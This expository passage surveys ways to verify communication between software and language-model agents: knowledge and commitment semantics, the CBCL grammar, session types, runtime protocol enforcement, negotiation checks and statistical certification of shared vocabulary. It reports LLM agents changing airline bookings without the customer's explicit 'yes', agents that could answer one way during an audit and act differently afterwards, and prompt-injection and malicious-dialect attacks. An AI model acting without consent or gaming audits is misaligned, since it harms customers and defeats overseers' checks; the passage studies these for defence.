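In his 1999 paper, Wooldridge replaced belief with a concept of knowledge that theorists of distributed systems already used. An agent's local state consists of its current position in its program and the values of its variables. The global state consists of the local states of all the agents. Agent i knows φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every global state where i's local state is the same as it is now, since i cannot tell those global states apart.

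For example, the payments agent might have a variable r that another program sets to 1 when a manager's approval appears in the register. If nothing else can set r to 1, and managers cannot withdraw approvals, a manager has approved the invoice in every state where r is 1. The agent therefore knows about the approval when r is 1, even if it has no file labelled "beliefs". If suppliers can also set r to 1 through a web form, r no longer guarantees approval, and an agent that still sent "inform" whenever r was 1 would break the rules of the language.

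Wooldridge built a small language on this definition, as a proof of concept, with four performatives. Three of them place these conditions on the sender:

- inform j that φ: Kᵢφ
- ask j whether φ: ¬(Kᵢφ ∨ Kᵢ¬φ)
- refrain from action α until φ: Kᵢ(¬doᵢ(α) W φ)

Here doᵢ(α) means that i is performing α now. W is a weak "until", and p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. So an agent may ask a question only if it doesn't know the answer, and may promise to refrain from something only if it knows that it will refrain.

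His example is a program of eight lines, which amounts to the following steps:

- Set x to 5.
- If x is not 5, inform j that x ≠ 5.
- Promise j not to send the message "x > 6" until x = 7.
- Keep adding 1 to x until x > 6.
- Inform j that x > 6.

Since x starts at 5, the program skips the first message and makes the promise. Then x rises to 6 and to 7, and the program sends its last message. An agent always knows the values of its own variables, so it knows that x > 6. It also keeps its promise, because x is 7 when it sends that message. When it made the promise, it already knew, in Wooldridge's sense, that it would keep it, since its program allows nothing else.

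If the program adds 3 each time instead of 1, x jumps from 5 to 8 without ever being 7, so the agent breaks its promise by sending the last message, even though that message is still true. To rule out such cases, Wooldridge describes the program with formulas about time, adds the rule that agents know their own variables, and proves the conditions from these. He only sketches the proof, calling it straightforward but somewhat lengthy.

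His remaining performative commits the sender to performing α before φ becomes true:

Kᵢ¬((¬doᵢ(α)) W φ)

That is, i knows it will not happen that α remains undone until φ. Wooldridge comments that φ may never become true and that α may then never be performed, but his formula does not allow this. If α remains undone forever, "α remains undone until φ" is true under the weak "until", so its negation is false and the sender has violated the condition. An agent that commits to paying before a contract ends would have to pay at some point even if the contract never ended. The slip does not damage his general argument, but it shows that a specialist can misread his own formula even with only four performatives to define.

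The approach has two drawbacks. First, an agent can know only what is true, because the current state is always one of the states that look the same to it. An agent that passes on a false report in good faith therefore breaks the rules, although its message would count as sincere under FIPA. An agent that has read a weather forecast may inform others that rain is forecast, but not that it will rain. Second, what one agent knows depends on which states the whole system can reach, so the observer needs the programs of all the agents, which suppliers are unlikely to hand over.

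Vieira and colleagues kept the concept of belief but tied it to one programming language, AgentSpeak. Every AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, a set of facts that changes as the agent perceives its environment, so an observer can look up what the agent believes. They also define how an incoming message changes the receiver's state, which most earlier definitions had neglected. They acknowledge that their approach formally applies only to AgentSpeak agents. Sincerity is also easy to achieve under such a definition, because a dishonest programmer can have the agent add "the goods have left the warehouse" to its belief base just before it sends the message.

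### A promise as a public commitment

The computer scientist Munindar Singh also objected in 1998, as Vieira and colleagues note, that nobody can check whether a message meets a definition based on mental states. He wanted to define messages by their public consequences, so that a message changes what agents owe each other and anyone who can see the exchange can keep track of those obligations. Human institutions often work this way. For example, the winning bidder at an auction owes the price even if she never meant to pay it.

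A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and a result that the debtor must bring about if the condition is met. On 1 March, the payments agent writes to Nordhaus: "If you deliver the pump by 20 March, we will pay 12,000 euros by 31 March." The message creates this commitment:

C(payments, Nordhaus, pump delivered by 20 March, 12,000 euros paid by 31 March)

What happens to it depends on later events.

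| Event on record | Status of the commitment |
|---|---|
| No delivery by the end of 20 March | It lapses, and nobody owes anything |
| The warehouse records the pump on 18 March | The payment is now due by 31 March |
| After delivery, the bank records 12,000 euros on 29 March | Discharged |
| After delivery, 31 March passes without a payment | Violated |
| After delivery, Nordhaus waives the payment on 25 March | Released, with no violation |

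An auditor needs the message log, the warehouse records and the bank statement to determine the status. The payments agent's program can remain a trade secret.

In FIPA-ACL, by contrast, the same promise would be an "agree", which FIPA defines as a kind of "inform" in which the sender reports that it intends to perform the action once a condition is met. If the payments agent sincerely intends on 1 March to pay, and drops the intention on 2 March, it has still used "agree" correctly, because its report to Nordhaus was true when it was sent. Under Wooldridge's 1999 definition, however, the payments agent may make the promise only if it already knows that it will order the payment. It cannot know this if the finance director can block payments, so it could hardly ever promise anything.

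Commitments can also cover statements of fact. When the purchasing agent informs the payments agent that the manager has approved the invoice, it commits to the approval being in the register. If the entry is missing, the purchasing agent has violated that commitment, regardless of what it believed.

The disadvantage is that a violation can be detected only after it has happened. Until the end of March, a payments agent that never meant to pay looks the same as an honest one. If the promise has no deadline, no observer can establish a violation, because the agent might still pay. Some messages cannot be checked against any public record. When a buyer's agent claims during a negotiation that it has a better offer elsewhere, the seller may never be able to find out whether this is true. Detecting a violation also does not get the 12,000 euros paid, so the parties still need a court, a deposit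 or some other means of enforcement.

### Language-model agents

When today's purchasing agent writes "The manager has approved it", its state consists largely of the language model's weights and the text in the model's context (instructions, messages and tool results). Wooldridge's definition of knowledge can in principle apply to this state. The agent knows about the approval only if a manager has approved the invoice in every situation in which the context could contain the same text. It therefore knows if the text is a reply from the approval register that nobody else can forge, but not if the text comes from a supplier's email, because a supplier can write the same email without any approval.

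This definition is useful in practice, although it gives no insight into the model. A policy engine can block an "inform" about an approval unless the matching register reply is attached. The proof is then about the engine and the register, and it holds whether or not the model understood the reply or would have written the same sentence without it.

FIPA's definition requires more, namely a state that counts as believing the content even when the content is false. In a language model, that state might be a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a statement as true. The pattern would have to be measurable, appear however the statement was worded, and remain linked to the model's later behavior. Researchers could establish this only by experiment, so "the agent believes φ" would enter a proof as a premise with an error rate.

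Recent work on agent languages can still take beliefs for granted. In *µACP*, Mallick and Chebolu (2026) present a language of four verbs, "ping", "tell", "ask" and "observe", for small devices. They argue that these verbs can reproduce any FIPA conversation with finitely many states and a limited depth of nesting, and they prove that agents stay within fixed budgets of memory, bandwidth, computation and energy. "Tell" still requires the sender to believe the content. The model takes beliefs as basic facts and updates them when messages arrive, but no rule derives them from the workings of a program. It also leaves open whether an agent plans, reacts or learns. *µACP* therefore doesn't identify a state of a language model that an observer could tie to belief, and without one nobody can check whether a language-model agent uses FIPA's "inform" correctly.

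Commitments carry over more easily, because an auditor can follow them without seeing the model, but they can be hard to recognise. A FIPA agent chose its performative from a list, whereas a language model may write "We should be able to get this paid by Friday", which could be a promise or a forecast. Current protocols such as A2A don't settle which it is because, as Mallick and Chebolu observe, they lack a formal semantics.

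One remedy is to have the agent fill in a short form alongside its text, with fields for the debtor, the creditor, the amount, the condition and the deadline. A program can track a commitment from the form, and proofs about the format and order of messages can ensure that no payment falls due before the supplier has accepted. The form might still differ from the text, so the companies would have to agree in advance which is binding. If they choose the form, a supplier's agent that reads only the text may start building a pump without a binding promise of payment.

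## CBCL and protocol types, or proofs about the form and order of messages

A program can check a message's form and its place in a conversation without knowing what any agent believes, so both checks avoid the problem that made KQML and FIPA-ACL unverifiable. Both also allow general proofs. In *CBCL*, O'Connor (2026) describes a language that agents can extend while running, and proves that every extension keeps the messages easy to check. The name stands for Common Business Communication Language and comes from a 1982 proposal by John McCarthy. He wanted programs that could at first only order goods by stock number to be able to learn later how to ask about specifications and prices. KQML also let its users agree on new performatives, but it put no formal limits on them.

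### Why grammar matters for security

O'Connor starts from language-theoretic security, a branch of computer security research built on the idea that the grammar of a program's input determines how hard the input is to check. If the grammar allows two readings of "a token or a password and a permit", a filter may approve a message under one reading and the receiver may act on the other. A very expressive input language can also let an attacker make the receiving program perform computations its designers never intended.

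Theorists sort languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them:

- A regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory. It cannot express nesting of unlimited depth, and agent messages do nest, for example when a signed envelope contains a message that contains a list.
- A context-free language needs a stack, which can keep track of nesting. Its grammar may be ambiguous, and no algorithm can tell for every two such grammars whether they describe the same language.
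- A deterministic context-free language also needs a stack, but the machine never has to guess as it reads from left to right. Every such language has an unambiguous grammar.
- A recursively enumerable language may need a full computer, and there may be no procedure that always determines whether a text belongs to it.

O'Connor restricts all CBCL messages to a deterministic context-free language. This gives CBCL what it needs, since any two correct parsers build the same tree from the same message. O'Connor's claim that this is the smallest class to combine nesting with guaranteed agreement between parsers is slightly too strong. Visibly pushdown languages, which O'Connor uses for additional checks, form a smaller class that can also handle nested parentheses.

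### Tracking a shipment

CBCL has eight core performatives, including "tell", "ask", "reply", "ok", "error", "hello" and "bye". A message is a list in parentheses, such as `(ask @nordhaus "Has the pump left the warehouse?")`.

Agents add performatives by defining a dialect, a named collection of new message types with a template for turning each into core messages. The definition is itself a CBCL message, with the label "meta", so the parser that reads ordinary messages can read it too. O'Connor's example is a dialect called "logistics", which adds the performative "track-shipment". Its definition contains:

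- limits on how much work the dialect may cause, such as 4,096 characters of output
- the parameters of "track-shipment", which are a package number and, optionally, a route and a priority
- a template that puts these into a "tell" to the tracking service, with the priority "normal" if the sender gives none
- a worked example of an input and the output it should produce

One agent can ask another whether it supports "logistics" and, if not, send it the definition in a "teach" message. Once both have installed the dialect, an agent can write:

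```
(lang logistics
  (track-shipment "PUMP-7" :route "Kiel-Graz"))
```

The tag "lang" and the name after it identify the dialect. The expander looks up the template, inserts the package and the route, and fills in the missing priority:

```
(tell @tracking-svc
  (shipment-request :package "PUMP-7"
                    :route "Kiel-Graz"
                    :priority "normal")
  :domain logistics)
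```

The result is an ordinary "tell".

### Three constraints and 176 theorems

A dialect from a stranger could be an attack, so an agent checks it against three constraints before installing it.

- **No recursion.** A performative may not occur in its own template, either directly or by way of other templates. O'Connor's test cases include a performative "bomb" whose template contains "bomb" twice, and a "ping" that expands to "pong" while "pong" expands to "ping".
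- **Resource bounds.** A dialect may use at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of output and one second of checking time. These limits matter even without recursion. A template that repeats its parameter 100 times turns a parameter of 100 characters into 10,000, and the expander stops before it finishes.
- **Protected core.** No dialect may redefine a core performative. Otherwise an attacker could redefine "tell" so that every ordinary message deleted a database table.

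O'Connor formalised the language in about 5,400 lines of Lean and proved 176 theorems, with no steps left unproved. Two of the theorems together show that the parser accepts exactly the messages that the grammar allows. Another shows that the parser always finishes within its budget of four steps per character plus one.

The main result is that the language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. This needs a proof because combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce one that isn't. Take the texts that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, and those with twice as many b's as a's. A machine can recognise either language by stacking up the a's and then removing one for each b, or one for every two b's. To recognise both languages, it would have to select a method at the first b, when it has read only a's. But if every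 text begins with a 1 or a 2 to mark its language, that first symbol determines the method. In CBCL, the "lang" tag and the dialect's name serve as this marker. The core grammar is deterministic context-free, and adding a dialect with a new name preserves this property, so by induction it holds for any number of dialects. The proof requires all dialect names to be different, and an agent rejects a second dialect that has the same name but different content.

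These theorems are about the Lean version, but most users would run O'Connor's separate implementation, about 11,000 lines in the programming language Rust. Tests compare the Rust version with a parser generated from the Lean code. On a laptop-class chip, the Rust version parses and checks a simple "tell" message in less than 400 billionths of a second.

### False messages in perfect form

The purchasing agent's claim about its manager is easy to write in CBCL:

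```
(tell @payments "The manager has approved invoice 4471")
```

The parser accepts this message even if the claim is false, because it allows any English sentence inside the quotation marks, including an instruction to transfer money to a thief.

O'Connor acknowledges that CBCL guarantees correct syntax but cannot formally constrain meaning. Dialect authors must convey meaning mainly through the worked examples. A receiving agent can run these through its own expander and compare the results, which would expose a faulty template. The comparison would not show that a carrier takes "normal" to mean two days while its customer takes it to mean a week, because both would expand the message identically. O'Connor borrows Singh's idea of public commitments, so that an agent that installs a dialect commits itself to the dialect's declared meaning and can be held to it. But with only a few examples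 to go by, the two sides might well disagree about what the carrier had committed to.

O'Connor also argues that CBCL addresses the cause of prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions that a language model then follows. CBCL keeps definitions separate from content, so the parser never confuses the two. But a language model may still read the quoted sentence, and the grammar doesn't prevent the model from obeying it.

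### Is natural language undecidable?

O'Connor justifies abandoning natural language by claiming that determining whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm would require solving undecidable problems. This is true of messages to an agent that can run any program. For example, such an agent might receive the message "Run program P, and when it finishes, delete the customer database." If the agent obeys, the message causes this harm if and only if P finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes, so no procedure can determine for every such message whether it will cause this harm.

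The difficulty comes mostly from what the agent can do, not from English. A CBCL "tell" that contained P and the same order would be just as undecidable. O'Connor's comparison of protocols obscures this. O'Connor rates the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting agents to tools, by everything that can happen after a message arrives, including what the tools do, but rates CBCL only by its parser and expander. CBCL would deserve the same rating if it had the same tools behind it. The formats themselves are fairly similar, since MCP and A2A both use JSON-RPC, whose nested fields a program can also check mechanically.

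Undecidability rules out a monitor that judges every message correctly, but a cautious monitor can still refuse any message it cannot classify, although this will block some harmless ones. If the agent may run programs for at most an hour, one could in principle run P for an hour on an isolated copy and observe the result. A payments agent can also check the transfer it is about to make, without predicting what a message might lead to. O'Connor therefore goes too far in concluding that no monitor can reliably determine what agents have agreed if the validity of their language is undecidable. The better argument for CBCL is that its parsers provably agree on the structure of every message, whereas nobody can prove that two language models will interpret an English sentence the same way.

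### A purchase that never finishes

CBCL's templates cannot check that a reply belongs to an earlier message, so well-formed messages can still arrive in the wrong order. Session types, which computer scientists have developed since the 1990s, describe the order of messages in a conversation as ordinary types describe data. Multiparty session types extend this to three or more participants.

Consider a purchase with three messages. The buyer pays the bank, the bank tells the seller that the money is there, and the seller tells the buyer that the goods are on their way. A global type describes the whole conversation:

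buyer → bank: payment(euros) . bank → seller: paid(euros) . seller → buyer: shipped(date) . end

*Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) explains the usual next step, projection, which extracts from the global type what each participant has to do. With "!" for sending and "?" for receiving, the projections are:

- buyer: bank!payment . seller?shipped . end
- bank: buyer?payment . seller!paid . end
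- seller: bank?paid . buyer!shipped . end

Now suppose that a cautious programmer has the buyer wait for the shipping notice before it pays:

- buyer: seller?shipped . bank!payment . end

Suppose a buyer is waiting for a shipping notice from the seller, the seller for a message from the bank, and the bank for the buyer's payment. If each must receive its message before sending its own, nobody ever sends anything, which is a deadlock. It is easy to miss because each pair agrees on the message to be exchanged, so checking the pairs separately isn't enough. *Comparing Type Systems for Deadlock Freedom* (2018) describes a standard system of two-party session types that guarantees matching messages but does not exclude deadlock.

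The global type does exclude it. The buyer's projection starts with sending the payment, but the cautious program starts by receiving, so a type checker rejects the program before anyone runs it.

The deadlock theorem in *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* (2024) applies only when each program plays one role in one conversation. A buyer and a seller in the middle of two purchases can get stuck on both, even though each purchase follows the global type. This happens if the buyer won't pay for the first until the second has shipped, and the seller won't ship the second until the first is paid for.

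### Protocols for language models

Choices complicate projection. If the seller may find that the pump is out of stock, the bank has to learn whether to expect a refund. Multiparty session types normally reject a protocol in which a participant's next step depends on a choice it cannot learn about. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, describe ZipperGen, a system that adds the missing messages itself. Every choice in a workflow has an owner, and the owner's program tells the other participants what it chose. They proved in Lean that, as a result, every well-typed workflow has a projection and is free of deadlock. The proof also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running, because the model only has to produce the global description.

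ZipperGen treats each call to a language model as a black box that takes an input and returns an output of the right type. The proof does not establish that a medical diagnosis in that output is correct. A workflow that is deadlock-free in theory can still stall if a human reviewer never answers.

A type checker needs a program to inspect, and there is none when a language model chooses its own next step. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore enforces the protocol while the agent runs, by offering the model only the tools that the current step allows. Sikaroudi tested this on 50 customer-service tasks for an airline whose policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The simulated customers first pushed back with answers like "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1, and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude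 Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never did, and its task success rate was not significantly different.

Sikaroudi points out that the zero is less impressive than it looks, because he used the same test for "yes" to control the tools and to count violations. The test checks for the words "yes", "yep" or "yeah", so it would accept "yes, but not that one". The ordinary agent's failures are more informative. In the first series of runs with Haiku, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with violations, because the bookings ended up as the customers wanted. An evaluation that checks only the final state of a database cannot detect skipped steps.

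### Temporal logic for A2A and MCP

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, specified properties that a system using both A2A and MCP should satisfy. In their model, a host agent divides a user's request into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents over A2A or to tools over MCP. If asked to draw up a budget and invest 1,000 dollars, the host might have one agent collect market data, another calculate the risk and a third make the investment.

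They state 16 properties of the host agent and 14 of the sub-tasks in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. AG means "at every moment, whatever happens", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens". The first property is that every request eventually gets a response:

AG( Request → AF Response )

A system breaks this rule if agent A can delegate a task to agent B and B can delegate it back to A, indefinitely. Other properties forbid bad steps. For example, the host agent may start a sub-task only when all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete, so the agent cannot invest before it has calculated the risk.

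Writing properties in logic also makes it possible to find conflicts between them, and this set contains one. Another property requires the host agent to eventually start every sub-task in its plan. If the agent that collects market data fails permanently, which the model allows for with a state called ERROR, the host agent must eventually start the investment and must also never start it. The properties can all hold only if no sub-task that others depend on ever fails permanently.

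Allegrini and colleagues have not yet checked any software against their list of properties, and they leave deriving models from code to future work. They also assume that a module correctly vets every outside agent and tool. One of their properties requires every call to another agent to get a response, but a host agent cannot guarantee one. It can only set a time limit and treat silence as a failure.

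### Checking a negotiation as it happens

A2A sets the states that a task can pass through, such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", but it has no rules for bargaining. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds message types for offers, acceptances and rejections, and rules for using them. For example, turn numbers must rise by one, and nobody may move the deadline. Each agent sends its messages through an MCP tool that accepts only the defined types. If a message breaks a rule, a checking program between the agents returns it to the sender. If a message is only suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program lets it through with a note.

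In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. An even split gives them 300 points in total. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they get 400. Efficiency is the share of those 400 points that the agents earn. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and rules.

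| Model | Rules | Agreement reached | Mean efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message types only | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message types and checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message types only | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message types and checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

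The gain in agreements is smaller than it appears in the table. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 negotiations scored as failures and found that two had ended in agreements that their scoring program had missed, which puts the true agreement rate at about 97 per cent. They consider the smaller spread of results the clearest benefit of the checks. The spread fell by almost half for Llama 3.1, but only from 0.066 to 0.058 for Llama 4 Scout, which could easily be chance with 30 negotiations. Even with the checks, the agents did only somewhat better than an even split.

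Taken literally, one of the printed rules also seems to wrongly forbid haggling over a single good. An offer lists the share of each good that its sender wants, and the two agents' latest demands for a good may not add up to more than the whole. If the first agent asks for 60 per cent of A, the second may ask for no more than the 40 per cent it has already been offered. The rule was probably meant for the final deal. The published results do not include how many messages the program rejected, so it is unclear whether the rule affected the results.

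A second experiment was an auction in which three agents valued an item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no agent can gain by bidding anything other than its true value. The agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each model. With Llama 4 Scout it bid 90 every time, but with Llama 3.1 it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The winner pays 65 with any of these bids, so the difference did not affect the outcome. But if a rival had bid 95, an agent that bid 100 would have paid 95 for an item it valued at 90. The checking program cannot prevent this, because the rules do not require agents to bid their true value.

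The experiments covered two models, both running on one company's servers. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao reached their usage limit for the models before they could try this task under the other sets of rules. They acknowledge that their program cannot detect manipulation in messages that follow the rules. For example, it would accept a valid offer that came with a false claim about a rival buyer.

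## Testing whether two agents mean the same thing by a word

Two agents can follow every rule of their protocol and still apply a word to different cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, warns that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in practice to each agent. It calls this a silent failure because each agent acts on its own interpretation.

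*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a company could run before it lets two agents work together. In its example, a policy agent tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent means every case that raises a concern, but the other agent flags only severe ones, some threats get through while both agents appear to be applying the same policy. This can happen even with two copies of one model, because fine-tuning, instructions and updates all affect how a model uses words, a change called semantic drift.

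The test produces statistics about how agents use a word, so it can show that the agents probably contradict each other rarely, but it cannot prove that they never will.

### Meaning as a pattern of yes and no

The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a local says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. A yes to another rabbit and a no to an owl would support the guess. Quine used the term "stimulus meaning" for the situations that prompt a yes to an expression together with those that prompt a no.

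An observer can collect such answers without knowing what the speaker believes, whereas FIPA's definition of "inform" required that knowledge. Schoenegger and colleagues replace the rabbits with "events", inputs with a public identifier, such as posts, images or transactions. Each agent receives an event and a term, and answers with assent, dissent or neutral. A public ledger records every answer, so an outsider can repeat the calculation.

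Quine knew that the method suits some words better than others. People can judge "red" by looking, but whether they say yes to "bachelor" depends on what they know about the man in front of them. "Approved" also depends on what the agents know. If only one of two agents can see the approval register, they will contradict each other about which invoices are approved, even though they mean the same thing. A tester can avoid this by including the register entry in the event.

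### From contradictions to a certificate

For each term, the procedure is:

- Ask both agents for a verdict on every event in a sample.
- Count the events on which both answered yes or no. Call this number k.
- Count the contradictions among them, where one agent said yes and the other no. Call this number c.
- Calculate an upper bound u on the true contradiction rate, which is the rate the agents would show over all events of this kind.
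- Certify the term if u is no higher than a chosen threshold, and if k is a large enough share of the events on which at least one agent took a position.

The agents then use only certified terms for decisions on which they must agree. They may use other words when less is at stake.

The bound is necessary because a short run of agreement proves little. Two agents that contradict each other on one event in ten still have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten events without a contradiction. Schoenegger and colleagues use a formula that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. With p̂ = c/k for the observed rate, it is:

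u = ( p̂ + z²/2k + z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/k )

The number z depends on how much confidence the tester wants. For 95 per cent it is about 1.645, so z² is about 2.706. If there are no contradictions, p̂ is zero and the formula shrinks to:

u = z² / (k + z²)

To bring u down to 5 per cent, k must be at least 51.4, so the agents need 52 comparisons without a contradiction. If they contradict each other once, they need 87.

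Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that the true contradiction rate of a certified term is at or below the threshold with at least the chosen confidence. This is only approximately right. A term whose true rate is just above 5 per cent should fail, but its chance of 52 agreements in a row is about 0.95⁵², or 7 per cent, and the theorem allows only 5 per cent.

The discrepancy arises because Wilson's formula approximates the true distribution of the counts with a normal curve. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that an exact interval has at least the promised confidence at every true rate, whereas a shorter approximate interval may fall below it at some rates. An exact interval requires a larger sample, but the increase is small here. Because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent, 59 comparisons are enough.

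The exact test still has a more serious problem. The 5 per cent is the chance that a bad term passes, but anyone relying on the certificate wants to know how likely a certified term is to be bad. Suppose a company tests 1,000 terms, of which 100 never cause contradictions and 900 do so at a true rate of 6 per cent. With 59 comparisons each, all 100 good terms pass, along with about 23 of the bad ones. Nearly a fifth of the certified terms are then over the limit. The theorem as worded would hold only if the tester also knew something about how common bad terms were before testing.

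Unlike proofs, statistical guarantees also weaken when they are combined. A conclusion that follows from a hundred proven steps is as certain as each step. But if a decision depends on ten certified terms, and the agents contradict each other on each term in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the other terms, they will differ on at least one term in about 40 per cent of cases.

### What a low contradiction rate can hide

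Neutral answers do not count as contradictions. Suppose one agent says yes to "escalate" on 600 events, and the other says yes on 60 of them and is neutral on the rest. The 60 comparisons contain no contradictions, so u is 4.3 per cent. Both agents took a position on a tenth of the events, which meets the minimum that Schoenegger and colleagues set in their simulations. The term passes, although the second agent is neutral on nine out of ten events to which the first says yes.

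Rare terms cause a different problem. Suppose each agent calls exactly one of 100 posts "harmful", but they choose different posts. They agree that the other 98 are not harmful, so there are two contradictions in 100 comparisons and u is 5.9 per cent. With a threshold of 6 per cent, the test would certify "harmful" even though the agents did not agree on any harmful post.

One remedy is to leave out the events that both agents reject. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes this approach in measuring how often two models make the same mistake. Its measure excludes the cases that both models get right and corrects for agreement expected by chance. A certificate for "harmful" could count only the posts that at least one agent called harmful, which would give an agreement rate of zero in this example.

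### Simulated agents and six colour words

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on two simulated agents with six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for the audit and 600 to measure the result, with a threshold of 5 per cent. To imitate the unreliability of real models, the simulation made 5 per cent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the others.

| How the agents differed | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Certified terms, out of six |
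|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different use of some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated use of all terms | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Most of the remaining disagreement must come from the noise, since two agents that each reverse 1 per cent of their verdicts will contradict each other about 2 per cent of the time. The test is therefore good at removing terms on which the agents really differ, but it also removes many harmless ones. In the noise-only case, the agents use all six words identically but still lose more than two of them on average. Small samples make such losses likely. At a true disagreement rate of 2 per cent, a term has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction.

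In the last case, 95 of 100 runs ended with no certified terms, which is the right result for agents whose words have nothing in common. But the largest improvement that Schoenegger and colleagues report, a 96 per cent reduction in disagreement, also comes from this case, in which the agents usually had no words left to disagree about.

### Two content moderators

The test on real language models was small. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, as content moderators. Each copy learned from 150 examples, and the mix of labels differed between the two sets so that the copies would apply the labels differently. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". The audit used 120 written scenarios and a threshold of 6 per cent.

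Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0 and 2 per cent. If the confidence level was again 95 per cent, 120 events allow at most two contradictions, so "sensitive" must have had two, and a third would have excluded it.

On 50 new events, the agents disagreed in 5.3 per cent of comparisons with all six terms and 2.6 per cent with the two certified ones. If they judged each term once per event, the two certified terms gave at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6 per cent must mean one or two contradictions. For two contradictions in 77 comparisons, Wilson's formula gives an upper bound of 7.5 per cent, which is above the 5.3 per cent for all six terms. The drop may be real, but the experiment is too small to establish it, and no other group seems to have repeated the test.

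The terms that failed matter more to a moderator than those that passed. Two agents restricted to "benign" and "sensitive" cannot tell each other that a post is harmful or that a human should look at it. A term also fails if there are too few comparisons, so failing the test does not prove that the agents disagree about the word. Some of the four might have passed with more events.

### Compounds, contexts and agents that cheat

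Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that certifying single words does not certify their combinations. Two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". A tester can add "high-risk" to the list as a separate term, but nobody can do this for every phrase that agents might write. The guarantee also does not cover words like "unless" that connect the certified terms.

Context is another difficulty, since "sensitive" may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. Schoenegger and colleagues reply that the audit can include events from both fields. If the agents share an understanding of the word in each field, they will agree, and if only one of them makes the distinction, the term will fail. But whether it fails depends on the share of events from each field. Suppose 8 of 400 audit events are medical and the agents contradict each other on those eight and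 no others. The upper bound is 3.5 per cent, so "sensitive" passes, even though the same agents would contradict each other about every patient record if a hospital installed them.

The procedure compares two agents, and the team expects it to extend to larger groups without structural changes, though with more audits. It would still have to test every pair, because A can agree with B, and B with C, while A and C disagree. B may be neutral on exactly the events where A and C contradict each other, and then neither comparison with B reveals the conflict.

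Finally, an agent may give one set of answers in the audit and act on another afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues consider this unlikely for now, because the agent would have to recognise the audit, foresee the consequences of its answers, keep up the pretence and later switch back, which they call "likely beyond current architectures". For more capable agents, they suggest unannounced audits and secret test events. Yet their introduction lists agents that behave differently during evaluation among the causes of diverging meanings. The agent's owner could also plan the deception. A supplier who wants his agent certified could train it on the customer's past verdicts, which are available in the public ledger.

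### When a word changes after the test

A certificate only covers how the agents use terms at the time of the audit. In a further 50-round simulation, one agent began to use a term differently in round 10. When the certified vocabulary was left unchanged, disagreement rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. This average stayed below the 5 per cent threshold because the other terms diluted the effect of the changed one, so checking the average alone would not have revealed the problem. Repeating the audit on fresh events removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but the vocabulary shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5 on average.

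To recover lost terms, Schoenegger and colleagues sketch a "renegotiation", in which the agent with fewer yes-or-no verdicts on record adopts the other's usage and both take the test again. This brought the vocabulary back to 4.0 terms. Under this rule, an agent that is never unsure will prevail over one that answers "neutral" when a case is unclear. They call the rule a simple heuristic and expect that real systems will need something better.

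A company that replaces the model behind one of its agents can also compare the new agent with the old one. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes running the old agent twice under identical conditions and treating the difference between the two runs as noise. A difference between the old agent and the new one counts as drift only if it is larger than that noise. The paper also recommends measuring at several levels, because an agent's statements can stay the same while its actions change. For example, a moderation agent might still say yes when asked whether to "escalate" a case, but no longer send any cases to a human.

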